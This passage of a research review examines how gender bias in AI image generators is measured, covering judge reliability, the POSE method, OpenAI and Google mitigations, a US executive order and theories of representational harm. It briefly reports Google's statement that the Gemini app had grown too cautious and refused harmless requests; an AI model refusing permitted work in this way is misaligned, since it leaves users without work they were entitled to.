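Twelve volunteers from the research group graded 300 of the pictures without seeing the prompts. On the 69 pictures from gender entries, their average grade correlated at 0.89 with the grades of one judge, Qwen3-VL, and at 0.85 with those of the other, Gemma-4. Across all 300 pictures the correlations were 0.76 and 0.78, so the judges' grades matched the volunteers' more closely on gender than on most other attributes. The volunteers also agreed with one another most on gender, where the correlation between pairs of volunteers averaged 0.78. The judges' correlations can be higher than this because averaging twelve people's grades removes much of the individual variation.

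The agreement looks stronger than it would be in ordinary use, for two reasons. First, the sample mixes neutral pictures with pictures made to show the stereotype or its opposite, and judges can agree about these extremes while disagreeing about the neutral pictures that an audit measures. Second, a correlation doesn't show whether one set of grades is consistently higher than another. On gender, the judges' grades differed from the volunteers' average by 0.74 and 0.84 points on a five-point scale.

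The choice of judge affects the average grade even more. On one subset of entries, Qwen3-VL gave Qwen-Image's neutral pictures an average of 3.22, while a third judge, InternVL3, gave the same pictures 1.65. The two judges still ranked four generators in nearly the same order. Average grades can therefore help to compare generators under one judge, but a grade of 3.2 out of 5 means little on its own.

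Individual grades can also be badly wrong. One prompt asked for a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall, which was meant as the opposite of a stereotype. Volunteers gave the picture an average of 0.42, but both judges gave it a 4, apparently because the trophies registered as a masculine cue and outweighed the presence of the woman, much as a dark room might mislead an encoder.

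### Smiling women

Other studies measure how a generator portrays the men and women it draws. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) call under-representation of a group "representational bias" and stereotyped portrayal "presentational bias". Presentational bias is close to what Chakraborty and colleagues call "depiction bias".

*Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023), by Luhang Sun and colleagues, measured how often women appeared and how they were portrayed in 15,300 DALL·E 2 pictures of 153 occupations. The generator showed too few women in male-dominated fields and too many in female-dominated ones. It also showed women smiling and with their heads tilted down more often than men, particularly in female-dominated occupations. Both kinds of bias were stronger than in Google Images results. Weinmann and colleagues later found broader smiles and more sideways head tilts among women in pictures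 from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, though the size of the differences varied by generator.

Because these studies infer gender from the finished pictures, they have trouble separating the gender of the people shown from how they are portrayed. If a classifier treats a smile as a sign of a woman, it will label some smiling men as women and widen the measured difference in smiling. The women may also appear mostly in jobs where everyone smiles. Receptionists have more reason to smile than welders, so pooling the two jobs would show women smiling more even if men and women in each job smiled equally often. Reporting results separately for different kinds of occupation reduces this second problem.

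Counting men and women can miss differences in the roles they are given when they appear together. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a study by Yixin Wan and Kai-Wei Chang in which generators gave the man the more powerful role when they drew a man and a woman together. Each such picture adds one man and one woman to the count, so it is scored as perfectly balanced.

### The same seed, with one word changed

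POSE, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues developed, fixes gender in the prompt. It asks for "a realistic photograph of a man working as" a chef, for example, and then for a woman, using the same starting noise for both. Within a pair, the changed word is the only cause of any difference, and averaging over many pairs shows which differences are systematic. The comparison has five steps:

1. Generate 50 pairs for each of 20 occupations, from electricians (2.9 per cent women in the American workforce) to hairdressers (92.1 per cent).
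2. Have a vision-language model describe each picture under eight headings, such as activity, gaze, expression and objects, while calling the subject "the person" and never mentioning gender.
3. Group similar phrases into a fixed list of between 533 and 599 visual concepts per generator, before comparing men with women.
4. Ask the model a yes-or-no question about every relevant concept in every picture.
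5. Subtract the men's rate from the women's, and then subtract the same difference for photographs of men and women with no occupation.

The method leaves hair length, facial hair and cosmetics out of the depiction score, because the generator may be using them to show the gender that the user asked for. The last step, known as difference-in-differences, separates what the occupation adds from how the generator draws women in general:

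role-specific gap = (women − men, in the job) − (women − men, with no job).

Suppose 60 per cent of the female chefs smile and 30 per cent of the male chefs do, a gap of 30 points. If the gap in plain portraits is 20 points, the other 10 points are specific to chefs.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested four generators whose files anyone can download: Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ. In all four, women were less often shown doing the work or looking down at it, and more often idle, posing or framed as in a portrait. Men were more often shown with the hose, the mop or the judge's gavel, and with watches and glasses that no prompt had mentioned. Women smiled more and frowned less. None of the pooled gaps changed direction from one generator to another.

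To summarise the gap, the team scored each picture on how closely its posture, activity, framing and objects matched the way the generator usually draws women. They based this stereotype on the other 19 occupations, so that an occupation's own pictures did not affect the stereotype they were scored against. The first row of the table gives the average difference in score between the woman and the man in a pair, in standard deviations.

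| | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev | PixArt-Σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depiction gap | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Occupations with a gap clearly above zero, out of 20 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 19 |
| Rank correlation of the gap with women's share of workers | −0.48 | −0.64 | −0.61 | −0.40 |

The negative correlations mean that the gap tends to be larger in occupations where women make up a smaller share of real workers, although the correlation for PixArt-Σ could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The kind of difference was similar across generators, but the occupations where it was greatest were much less consistent. Rankings of the 20 occupations by the size of the difference correlated at only 0.04 to 0.45 between generators, so results for one generator are a poor guide to which occupations are worst in another.

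Although no prompt mentioned age, the women looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator. The average gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator, and in three of the four generators it was larger in better-paid jobs. The ages are a classifier's estimates, so the measured gap would be too large or too small if the classifier's errors differed by gender.

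### How firm are the POSE results?

Comparing images of occupations with plain portraits is not enough to show that the occupation, and not gender alone, produces the gap in posture and activity. Chakraborty and colleagues draw that conclusion because the gap is absent from plain portraits. But as they note, nobody in a plain portrait has a task to perform, so men and women cannot differ in performing one. Women might also be shown posing when the prompt says they are walking a dog or repairing a bicycle at home. Comparing jobs with activities like these would show whether the gap is specific to work. The comparison with plain portraits is more convincing for smiles and age, which can vary in any portrait.

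The descriptions don't mention gender, but the model that writes them works from pictures that show whether the person is a man or a woman. It might be more likely to describe a man holding a pan as cooking than a woman doing the same. The team therefore used a second model to answer the closed questions for some of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures. All the main gaps had the same direction with both models, but the gap in performing a task was 19 points with the second and 6 with the first. Separate software for detecting objects and head position also supported the direction of the gaps. No people labelled the pictures, so the direction of the gaps is much better established than their size.

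The second model labelled the gender as unclear in 13 per cent of the pictures in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 was supposed to show a woman, but in only 1 per cent of those for a man. If that also held for neutral prompts, an audit that discarded unclear pictures would report about 53 per cent men when the true split was even. The size of this effect depends on the labeller, since the first model labelled essentially all of these pictures with the requested gender.

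POSE and *Smiling Women Pitching Down* also seem to disagree about whether women or men are more often shown with lowered heads. In DALL·E 2's pictures, women's heads pitched down more often than men's, whereas in POSE men more often looked down, at their work. The generators differ, and so does the meaning of a lowered head. It may look deferential when the person is smiling, but it shows concentration when the person is bent over an engine. Measuring the angle alone would not distinguish the two.

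### A gap can close in the wrong way

The researchers also used POSE to find when the difference arises. In most of the generators, the layout was largely settled in the first 10 to 20 per cent of the denoising steps. The researchers then made the generator follow the average of its predictions for a man and a woman during those early steps, and the user's request alone afterwards. This removed 58 to 72 per cent of the role-specific gap in posture, activity and objects, and at least 95 per cent of the pictures still showed the requested gender. Smiles and clothing changed much less because they form later.

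Part of the improvement came from showing men at work less often. The share of women performing a task rose by 3.4 to 10.2 percentage points, and the share of men fell by 2.2 to 5.8. A score based only on the difference between the two shares improves with either change, but a user who asked for a working man may not consider the drop for men an improvement.

Results for another method, Fair Diffusion, showed a weakness in the summary score. On Stable Diffusion 2.0 the method cut the gap almost to zero (0.02), but in some pairs it had only swapped the roles, so that the woman mopped while the man stood by. Gaps in opposite directions cancelled out in the summary score, just as all-male and all-female jobs cancel out in a pooled headcount. When the team added up the role-specific gaps regardless of direction, the total was 129 per cent of the original.

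### Two more invented generators

POSE's prompts name the gender, so it cannot measure how often a generator draws women when the prompt doesn't mention gender. Suppose Generator D draws men and women equally often in every job, but its men are always working and its women are always posing. Generator E draws every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman unless the user asks otherwise, but it shows both genders working in the same way. The table shows the result each method should produce.

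| Method | Generator D | Generator E | What the score leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount by occupation | No skew | Maximum skew | How the people are shown |
| T2IAT | Close to zero | Large difference between the jobs | Which features made the pictures similar |
| Clusters, as in *Stable Bias* | Similar spread for each job | Different clusters for each job | What a cluster stands for |
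| OpenBias and TIBET | Even on gender | Biased, if the model proposes gender | What the model failed to propose |
| Graded score, as in IMPLICIT-Bench | Depends on the stereotype in the entry | High, if the entry names the job's stereotype | What one point on the scale means |
| POSE | Large gap in activity and posture | No gap | How often each gender appears by default |

T2IAT does not detect the stereotyping in Generator D because half of the generator's neutral pictures resemble the masculine set and half resemble the feminine set, and the two halves cancel out in the average. Plotting each picture's association would show two separate groups, but the reader would still have to look at the pictures to learn that the people in one group were posing.

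Headcounts are the easiest of these results to check, because a reader who doubts that 96 of 100 engineers are men can look through the pictures. Readers can't check an association of 0.026 that way, or a grade whose average halves under another judge. POSE's separate concepts, such as the share of women shown performing a task, are nearly as easy to check as headcounts, though its summary score is not. Combining a headcount on neutral prompts with those concept rates on gendered prompts would detect stereotyping in both generators, and readers could verify either result by eye.

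## What have developers measured, published and changed?

Auditors can count the people in a generator's pictures, but only the developer can change the training data or the hidden instructions. OpenAI and Google have both described attempts to make their generators show a wider range of people. OpenAI has also published some measurements, though they are harder to interpret than most audits because the prompts are secret.

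### A filter that removed women

When OpenAI gave a small group of users access to DALL·E 2 in April 2022, it published a document on the generator's risks. According to Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist*, the sample pictures for "CEO" showed only white-looking men in suits, while those for "nurse" and "personal assistant" showed women. Gizmodo's *AI Image Generators Routinely Display Gender and Cultural Bias* adds that "builder" produced mainly pictures of men and "flight attendant" mainly pictures of women. OpenAI warned that the generator could harm people by reinforcing stereotypes and erasing or denigrating groups.

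*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that one of OpenAI's own safety measures had added to the gender skew. OpenAI built classifiers to find violent and sexual pictures in the training data and removed about 5 per cent of the collection. It then trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier generator, on the full collection and another on the filtered collection. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full collection drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost only men.

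Word counts from the captions suggested a cause, since filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14 per cent and of "man" by only 6 per cent. OpenAI guessed that the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often, that the classifiers were biased, or both. But this difference seems too small to explain the result for chief executives. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up 48 per cent of their combined uses afterwards. Either the filter removed a much larger share of the women executives or the generator magnified a small change. OpenAI published no counts of the pictures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

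The remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Another classifier estimated the probability that each picture came from the unfiltered collection, and its weight was

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture).

A picture with a probability of 0.8 got a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4, so pictures that resembled the removed ones counted for more. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1 per cent of their original values. The retrained GLIDE also behaved much more like the unfiltered copy. But OpenAI aimed only to undo the filter's effect, and the unfiltered copy already tended to show chief executives as men.

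### Words that the user did not type

In July 2022 OpenAI changed how DALL·E 2 handled prompts such as "firefighter", which describe a person without giving a race or gender. The only evidence of improvement in OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* is that users were 12 times as likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement gives no sample size, prompts or percentages, so the rise could have been from 1 to 12 per cent or from 8 to 96 per cent. Users may also have been responding only to greater racial diversity, with no change in the gender split.

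Users soon worked out the method. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes how Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked DALL·E 2 for "a person holding a sign that says". It drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar prompt produced a woman whose sign read "FEMALE". The software had apparently added these words to the end of the prompt. OpenAI told the magazine that it added a race and gender to underspecified prompts "with weights based on the world's population", but it declined to let the magazine run its own tests.

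If the software had added a gender to every such prompt and DALL·E 2 had always followed it, about half the people in every occupation would have been women. But in audits published in 2023, Naik and Nushi got mostly men for "person", and Luccioni and colleagues found that hardly any portraits for the most male-dominated jobs fell into clusters associated with women. Perhaps these auditors used a version of the service without the change, or the software added a gender to only some prompts.

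With DALL·E 3, OpenAI moved the job of varying the people in pictures to ChatGPT, which rewrites the user's request. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), people in pictures from an early trial were mostly white, young and female, so the company tuned ChatGPT's instructions to describe more varied people. It checked whether ChatGPT's rewritten text added race and gender where it should, and in what proportions. The card gives only a combined score, which OpenAI considers meaningful only for comparing configurations. The tuning raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second language model to rewrite the prompt again raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI launched the 64.0 version because of trade-offs that included speed.

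Rewriting also had side effects. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to things that were not human.

### Why a request for diversity can overshoot

*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* tested five generators on five occupations, using a plain prompt for each occupation, such as "A CEO in an office", and a second version with explicit diversity instructions. The table shows the percentage of women without and with the instructions. The last column gives the average skew, calculated from the published percentages.

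| Generator | Chief executive | Nurse | Software engineer | Teacher | Athlete | Average skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70 → 100 | 30 → 29 | 60 → 100 | 70 → 60 | 90 → 71 | 22 → 30 points |
| Imagen 4.0 | 50 → 90 | 100 → 40 | 0 → 90 | 100 → 100 | 40 → 100 | 32 → 38 points |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 43 | 90 → 100 | 40 → 22 | 31 → 30 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 50 → 36 points |
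| Grok-2 Image | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 10 | 50 → 48 points |

Averaged over the whole table, the share of women rose from 52 to 75 per cent, but the average skew stayed at 37 points. The instructions led to more pictures of women but did not, on average, bring the occupations closer to an equal split. Grok-2, for example, went from drawing only male chief executives to drawing only female ones.

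Each percentage is based on at most ten pictures, and some apparently on fewer, since ten pictures cannot give 29 per cent. With so few pictures, a move from 70 to 60 per cent is no evidence of a change, although a move from no women to all women is far too large to be due to chance. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* reports no significance tests and describes its 500 or so pictures as a pilot.

The overshooting probably happened because every request carried the same instruction, though the study did not test this explanation. A portrait of one person cannot be diverse, so the generator can follow the instruction only by drawing a different kind of person than it usually does, and it may do so every time. Adding a randomly chosen gender to each prompt, as OpenAI did in 2022, avoids this problem because the gender varies from one request to the next.

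### OpenAI's 2025 evaluation

OpenAI published its most detailed figures on gender in March 2025, in the addendum on 4o image generation, the new image generator built into its GPT-4o model. It ran automated tests on underspecified prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers, and compared the results with those from DALL·E 3.

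| Prompts | Generator | Men | Women | Entropy | Prompts that gave both genders in 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | DALL·E 3 | 86% | 14% | 0.17 | 35% |
| Individuals | 4o image generation | 79% | 21% | 0.27 | 46% |
| Groups | DALL·E 3 | 61% | 35% | 0.82 | 95% |
| Groups | 4o image generation | 56% | 44% | 0.95 | 100% |

(The shares for DALL·E 3's groups add up to 96 per cent, although a footnote states that OpenAI adjusted all the shares to total 100.)

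Every figure improved, and OpenAI concludes that 4o is less biased than DALL·E 3 while acknowledging that it still mostly draws men. But the entropy for individuals shows a larger problem than the 79 per cent does. If every prompt had given 79 per cent men, the entropy would have been

−0.79 log₂ 0.79 − 0.21 log₂ 0.21 ≈ 0.74,

and about 99 per cent of prompts would have given both genders in 20 draws. The reported figures are 0.27 and 46 per cent. So most prompts must have been nearly fixed on one gender, assuming that OpenAI calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged it, as its description suggests.

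The two figures together also give the average entropy of the prompts that produced both genders. The other 54 per cent had an entropy of zero, so the mixed prompts must have averaged 0.27/0.46, or about 0.59, which is the entropy of a split of roughly 86 to 14. For DALL·E 3, the same calculation gives about 89 to 11. The new generator therefore mixed the genders in more prompts, but even in those prompts it usually drew one gender far more often than the other.

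Women must have been the majority for at least 7 per cent of the prompts. The rarer gender's share of a prompt's pictures is never more than half the prompt's entropy, so an average entropy of 0.27 means that the rarer gender made up at most 13.5 per cent of the pictures on average. Women made up 21 per cent, so they cannot have been the rarer gender for every prompt. A split between prompts that lean towards men and prompts that lean towards women fits the stereotyped pattern that most audits have found, but OpenAI did not publish the results for individual prompts that would show whether the split followed stereotypes.

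Groups were much more balanced. One plausible reason is that a generator can vary the people within a single picture but makes each portrait independently.

OpenAI says its data "doesn't suggest there's a single 'correct' or ideal balance" of gender or race, but it treats higher entropy as better, and entropy is highest at an equal split. A generator that matched the American workforce would have an entropy of about 0.63 for engineers and 0.56 for registered nurses. Because the average is only 0.27, more variety would bring it closer to both the workforce figures and an equal split. The choice of ideal would matter more if the average were already 0.6 or 0.7. OpenAI eventually aims for a third ideal, in which pictures from underspecified prompts fit the user's location.

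OpenAI does not state how many prompts it used, which weakens the evidence of improvement. With 100 prompts for each generator, the rise from 35 to 46 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, though using the same prompts for both could narrow it. With 1,000 prompts for each, the rise would be clear.

The other weakness is the comparison with DALL·E 3. OpenAI's 2025 figure of 86 per cent men contradicts its 2023 card, which describes the default as female. It also contradicts the results of Hammad and Sowah, who got more women than men for nearly every prompt, and those of the plain prompts in the table above, which averaged 64 per cent women. The prompts differed, and ChatGPT's rewriting may have changed in between. Still, a generator that draws 79 per cent men looks better compared with OpenAI's figure for DALL·E 3 than with the results outside researchers got.

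### Variety where the request rules it out

In February 2024, Google withdrew the Gemini app's feature for drawing people, three weeks after launching it, because users had complained of inaccurate and offensive pictures. Google's account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), gives two causes. First, Google had tuned the app to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as people in particular historical settings. Second, the app had become too cautious over time and refused harmless requests.

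Raghavan, a senior vice president, promised extensive testing before the feature returned. He explained what kind of mistake had occurred, but he did not describe how the tuning worked or publish any measurements, so his account does not show how often the mistake happened.

A diversity score alone would not have revealed this mistake, and could even have risen because of it. Suppose a test has 80 prompts that leave gender open, such as "a doctor", and 20 that settle it, such as "the signers of the Declaration of Independence". The generator has the same entropy as 4o on the open prompts, 0.27, and correctly has zero on the rest, so its average is about 0.22. If the developer then makes the generator show equal numbers of men and women for the settled prompts, the average almost doubles, to about 0.42, even though the pictures of doctors have not changed and the historical pictures are now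 wrong.

OpenAI avoids this by testing the two kinds of prompt separately. Its 2025 test for ahistorical and unrealistic changes used prompts such as "The founding fathers" and measured the percentage of pictures whose attributes matched the expected ones. DALL·E 3 scored 92 per cent and 4o scored 97 per cent. The test covers only unrequested changes, because OpenAI wants the generator to comply when a user explicitly asks for an inaccurate version. 4o improved on both tests, so its extra variety probably did not come from diversifying every prompt.

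The accuracy test can also be misleading on its own, because a generator that drew everyone as a white man would get the Founding Fathers right. The test also needs prompts for which white men would be wrong, such as the nuns of a medieval convent. OpenAI published only two example prompts and no separate result for gender, so outsiders cannot check whether its test included enough such prompts. The test may also have been fairly easy, since DALL·E 3 did much worse on the historical events that Wan and colleagues compiled.

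### The American order on "woke AI"

The Gemini episode also influenced American policy. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order does not name the model, but the description fits Gemini. The order attributes the changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy, whereas Google described a failure to allow for exceptions.

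The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models whose developers followed two principles: "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy, and "ideological neutrality". Companies that sell to the government have to meet the terms of their contracts, but the order does not regulate what they offer to the public.

The order is much clearer about images of the Founding Fathers, where historical accuracy settles the question, than about images of doctors. It lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI, which could cover software that secretly adds "female" to a prompt that leaves gender open. The order allows developers to build in such judgments if users can readily find out about them, which a company can show by disclosing its system prompt or evaluations. It sets no baseline for an unmanipulated picture, so it does not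 settle whether a generator that draws 96 men in every 100 engineers is neutral.

Its definition of a large language model also requires natural-language responses, so it seems to include a chatbot that can draw but not a program that produces only pictures. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the implementing memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, directs agencies buying image tools to use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documentation to request. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

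Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and some were still issuing rules months later. The Department of Energy instructed its contracting staff on 8 May in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for many agencies, drafted a standard AI clause. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the clause, including its "unbiased AI principles". The agency then issued contract language ahead of formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The language took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). On 23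 October, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Defense Department had issued guidance to support the two principles, so the order was still in force then.

### What recent documents leave out

In 2025 OpenAI called entropy and the share of prompts that produce both genders "key metrics" for its future work on gender. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) include neither metric. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) don't give results on demographic defaults either.

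| Document | Date | What it measures | Gender defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, DALL·E 3 | October 2023 | Rewritten prompts, among other tests | Described in words, with a combined score for rewriting |
| OpenAI, 4o image generation | March 2025 | Policy violations, demographic defaults, ahistorical changes | Shares, entropy and frequency of both genders |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | People's ratings of quality and factual accuracy | No results |
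| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 2026 | Ratings of quality, factual accuracy and variety of artistic style | No results |
| OpenAI, Images 2.0 | April 2026 | Policy violations, biological risk | No results |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5 | September 2026 | Policy violations, biological and cyber risk | No results |

The companies may have kept testing despite the omission. Both of Google's cards mention further safety evaluations without giving the results, and refer readers to the cards for the underlying language models. Federal agencies may also learn more than the public, because Vought's memorandum allows them to ask sellers for the methods and results of their bias evaluations. The cards do not explain the omission. All four appeared after the executive order, which alone is only weak evidence that the order influenced the omission.

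These results are missing even though developers measure other things. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports how often the system blocked or avoided forbidden pictures in each of nine categories, and it tests whether the differences from Images 2.0 are statistically significant. The 2025 gender figures had no such tests. Google lists historically accurate scenes among the intended uses of both its models, but neither model card reports how often the people in those scenes have the right gender. Google withdrew the feature in 2024 because of this kind of error.

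## Can a stereotyping score be turned into a measure of harm?

OpenAI's 4o image generation had a higher entropy than DALL·E 3, but entropy does not measure harm, and OpenAI did not estimate how much less harm the newer pictures did. Such an estimate would require deciding what the harm consists of, which researchers disagree about. They would also need to know how the harm changes with the gender split, and only a few experiments bear on that.

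### Is the harm in the picture or in the viewer?

Katzman and colleagues treat representational harm as a property of a system's outputs. They consider an output harmful if it helps to reproduce a social hierarchy, by portraying one group as inferior to others or confining it to a subordinate position.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, develop a related view for chatbots and other language software. Speech act theory separates what a speaker does by saying something from what happens as a result. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and someone passing the salt is an effect of it. In the same way, Corvi and colleagues separate stereotyping, which is a kind of output, from its effects, and they place the harm among the effects. They hold that one effect, the further entrenchment of a harmful hierarchy, occurs as soon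 as the system produces the output. Changes in what people believe or feel may come then or later.

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, object that most definitions of representational harm rely on observable behaviour and leave it unclear whether an output causes inequality or only reflects it. They want the definition to cover changes in people's thoughts, feelings and emotions that may leave someone worse off. In their example, a person whom software rates as a credit risk but still approves for a loan may come away with a lower opinion of themselves. Psychologists have questionnaires for some of these changes, such as the Social Phobia Inventory for social anxiety, but Chien and Danks warn that many would need adapting.

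The disagreement matters for audits. Girrbach and colleagues generated more than three million pictures, and probably no one ever looked at most of them. If pictures entrench a hierarchy as soon as they are generated, that audit did a great deal of harm, which is hard to believe. Someone who thinks pictures entrench a hierarchy could reply that they do so only once they circulate. That seems right, but it makes the harm depend on circulation, which audits do not measure.

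Suppose a generator drew women engineers only as decoration for the men's workshop, and every viewer was so used to such pictures that nobody's beliefs or feelings changed. If harm requires a change in somebody's mind, these pictures would count as harmless, and in general such pictures would count as less harmful the more used to them the audience became. Many people would still think that these pictures wronged women.

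It is also harder to say what a picture does than what a sentence does. "All engineers are men" is plainly a stereotyping sentence, but a picture of a man at a drawing board shows nothing about other engineers. A set of 100 pictures, 96 of them showing men, is closer to a generalization, but someone who asks for one picture never sees the set. Corvi and colleagues limit their framework to language, and to individual outputs rather than distributions. They expect it to extend to other cases with some adaptation, but leave that to later work.

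### One count, several harms

Katzman and colleagues distinguish four types of representational harm. A system can stereotype a social group, demean it by suggesting that its members deserve less respect, erase it by failing to recognise its members or what matters to them, or reify it by treating its boundaries as natural and fixed.

A surplus of male engineers could count as stereotyping, because it ties the job to men, or as erasure, because women engineers are missing. It is weak evidence that the pictures demean women, unless women appear mainly in lower-status jobs. A headcount also barely measures reification, which would be greater if every woman in the pictures had long hair and makeup.

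In their review of software that tags photographs, Katzman and colleagues sorted the existing measurements into five families and found that each could be used for all four harms. They therefore recommend stating which harm a measurement is meant to address, because readers cannot infer it from the method.

The choice matters in practice because a remedy for one harm can worsen another. Showing equal numbers of men and women makes women engineers visible. But Katzman and colleagues point out that forcing different groups to have similar distributions can deny the role that group membership plays in people's lives, which is itself a kind of erasure. For example, a brochure in which half the engineers are women could hide the fact that the company employs few of them.

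Audits should also identify who is harmed. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* notes that captioning software could harm both the people in the pictures and the people who receive the captions, and it studies the first group. The engineer in a generated picture does not exist, so the people who could be harmed are the viewers and women as a group, including women who never see the picture.

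### Is the share of male engineers a valid measure?

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. They call these things constructs, and they say a score has construct validity if it measures the construct it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these methods to the study of computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness*.

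One of their examples is software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's needs. But Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with the same needs. In one such model, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black. Even perfectly accurate cost data would not have made cost a better proxy for need. Likewise, an audit can accurately count the men and women in generated images of engineers without measuring harm.

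Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe four levels in a measurement: the broad idea, an explicit definition, the instrument and the resulting numbers. They argue that AI researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument. In the engineer example, the broad idea is stereotyping harm, the instrument is a set of prompts with a labeller and a formula, and the number is 96 per cent. The missing definition might be "how much the pictures make viewers underestimate the number of women engineers" or "how excluded women feel when they see the pictures". A headcount alone is not enough to measure either, and each would need its own instrument.

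Both papers list seven kinds of evidence about validity. The table shows how each applies when the share of men among pictured engineers is used as a measure of stereotyping harm.

| Validity | Question | Answer for the share of men |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, at least for a share as high as 96% |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the harm? | No. It omits how women are shown and who sees the pictures |
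| Convergent | Does it agree with accepted measures of the same harm? | Hard to test without an accepted measure |
| Discriminant | Does it also reflect other things? | Yes, including labelling errors and a general tilt towards men |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes, such as viewers' beliefs? | Partly, according to experiments with image search |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers expect of the harm, such as stronger objections from women? | Only indirect evidence, from errors in photo search |
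| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | Developers may improve it by overshooting or by diversifying historical figures |

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so a count that fails in one row can still be useful. Such checks are also feasible. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which proposes a score for search rankings, discusses what else its score might capture and how it relates to other fairness measures.

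Content validity depends partly on whether the formula combines its parts in the right way. A plain share gives every percentage point the same weight, but the first few women to appear may matter more than a few extra women near an even split, especially to a woman looking for any engineer who resembles her. Average skew also gives a surplus of men among nurses the same weight as a surplus of men among engineers, which assumes, perhaps correctly, that the two are equally harmful.

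A skew may not involve a stereotype. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects people stereotypically associate with men or women. Only 13 objects were called stereotypes by more than half of the participants asked about them. Earlier researchers had treated a link between men and keyboards as a stereotype, but none of the participants asked about keyboards did. An auditor who finds mostly men near keyboards would need further evidence to call that skew a stereotype.

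### What do pictures do to beliefs and choices?

Kay and colleagues ran the experiment that is easiest to connect to a headcount. They asked American online workers what percentage of people in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people image-search results with a manipulated share of women and immediately asked again. With shares written as numbers from 0 to 1, the fitted relationship was

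later estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × earlier estimate + 0.070 × share of women in the results.

Raising the share of women in the results from 4 to 50 per cent would therefore raise the average estimate by 0.070 × 46, or about 3 percentage points. The standard error of 0.024 gives a range of roughly 1 to 5 points. The average estimate would move by 7 points only if the results went from all men to all women. Kay and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as an average shift of about 7 per cent, and *Representativeness and face-ism*, a later study of image search, repeats that figure.

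The participants' first estimates were already close to the truth. Actual employment shares accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in them. People evidently learn who does familiar jobs from many sources, and seeing one page of pictures changes their estimates little.

The effect was much larger for unfamiliar jobs. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans image results for chandlers, drapers, perukers and lapidaries, jobs that most participants knew almost nothing about. The pictures showed nine men for every woman for some jobs and equal numbers for others. Participants then said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job. They chose a woman 31 per cent of the time after seeing the mostly male pictures and 58 per cent after the even ones.

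Participants also chose between a man and a woman applying for each job. The published test statistics imply that they picked the woman about 39 per cent of the time after seeing mostly male pictures and 64 per cent after seeing an equal mix of men and women, so they favoured women even when the pictures were balanced. In two further experiments, with 137 and 128 people, mostly female pictures moved choices towards women.

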